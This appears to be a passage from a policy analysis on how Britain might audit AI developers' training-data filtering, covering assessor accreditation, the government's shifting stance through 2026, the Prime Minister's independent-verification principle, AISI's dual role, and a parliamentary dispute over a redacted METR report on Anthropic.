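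Accreditation could undo that advantage. A clearinghouse has to test whether its assessors are competent, most obviously by giving them documents whose correct labels are already known. If it took those documents from the WMDP papers, it would select people who agree with WMDP's labels. It would do better to include disputed documents and examine how candidates justify their answers.

A clearinghouse would also need a way to access a developer's data, and assessors with the security clearance to read what a filter removed. Ministers would probably ask AISI to vet the assessors or lend its own staff.

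### The government's position in December 2026

In the response that SCL summarises, the government accepted the case for AI-specific legislation and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Its tone had changed by April 2026, when an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that Britain preferred to regulate nearly all AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament.

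Regulation at the point of use is poorly suited to training-data filtering, though it works for a diagnostic tool that a health regulator can examine in the hospital that buys it. A developer filters its data months before anyone uses the model, and once it releases the weights, the people most likely to misuse them will not report their use to a regulator.

After the incidents of the summer, ministers did not promise legislation. Narayan (2026) told Byrne in a letter of 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". According to Byrne, senior officials admitted at the hearing three weeks later that the government had not decided how or when to act. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation and called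 for immediate action.

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons committees. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he sets out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. Under the verification principle, independent experts would check how well developers manage risks, and might work inside the companies.

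Like the evaluators in America's draft SAFE AI Act, experts placed inside a company could examine a filter before pretraining, watch staff run it and see which exemptions they allow. Daily contact would create a strong familiarity threat, so the experts would need to rotate, and somebody outside the company would need to draw the samples. The principle leaves open who would employ the experts. If AISI did, it would still be both research partner and auditor, but inside the developer's offices.

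AISI helped shape the announcement. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had written to Burnham the day before that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham quoted the letter and named the institute as one source of the new policy. Ministers would probably turn to AISI again when deciding what independent verification should involve, including for methods that AISI had helped develop.

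Burnham plans to seek international agreement before any dedicated British legislation, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would include independent checks. Seeking agreement first makes sense because a British law could not easily reach training data held in America or China. But an agreement among G20 members could take years, and until then AISI would still have to ask for access.

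The government has not yet formally answered the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It normally has two months to reply to a select committee, so its response would be due in mid-January 2027. Byrne told Burnham that the four principles echoed the committee's report. The principles match the report on independent verification, but the committee also wants statutory powers, which Burnham has postponed.

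Parliament's own powers of scrutiny are also limited. AISI took almost two months to confirm a meeting that the same committee, then the Business and Trade Committee (2026), had requested in July. In October, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, published a partly redacted report on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic broadly agreed with the conclusions but declined to give the committee the full text, saying that public disclosure of the redacted material could help other developers move faster.

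In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied on 4 December that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the redacted passages, but not a reason to withhold them from a committee that would keep them confidential. Byrne asked Anthropic to send the unredacted report by 11 December. A filter audit would raise the same dispute, since a developer could call its keyword list, threshold and residue count commercially sensitive.
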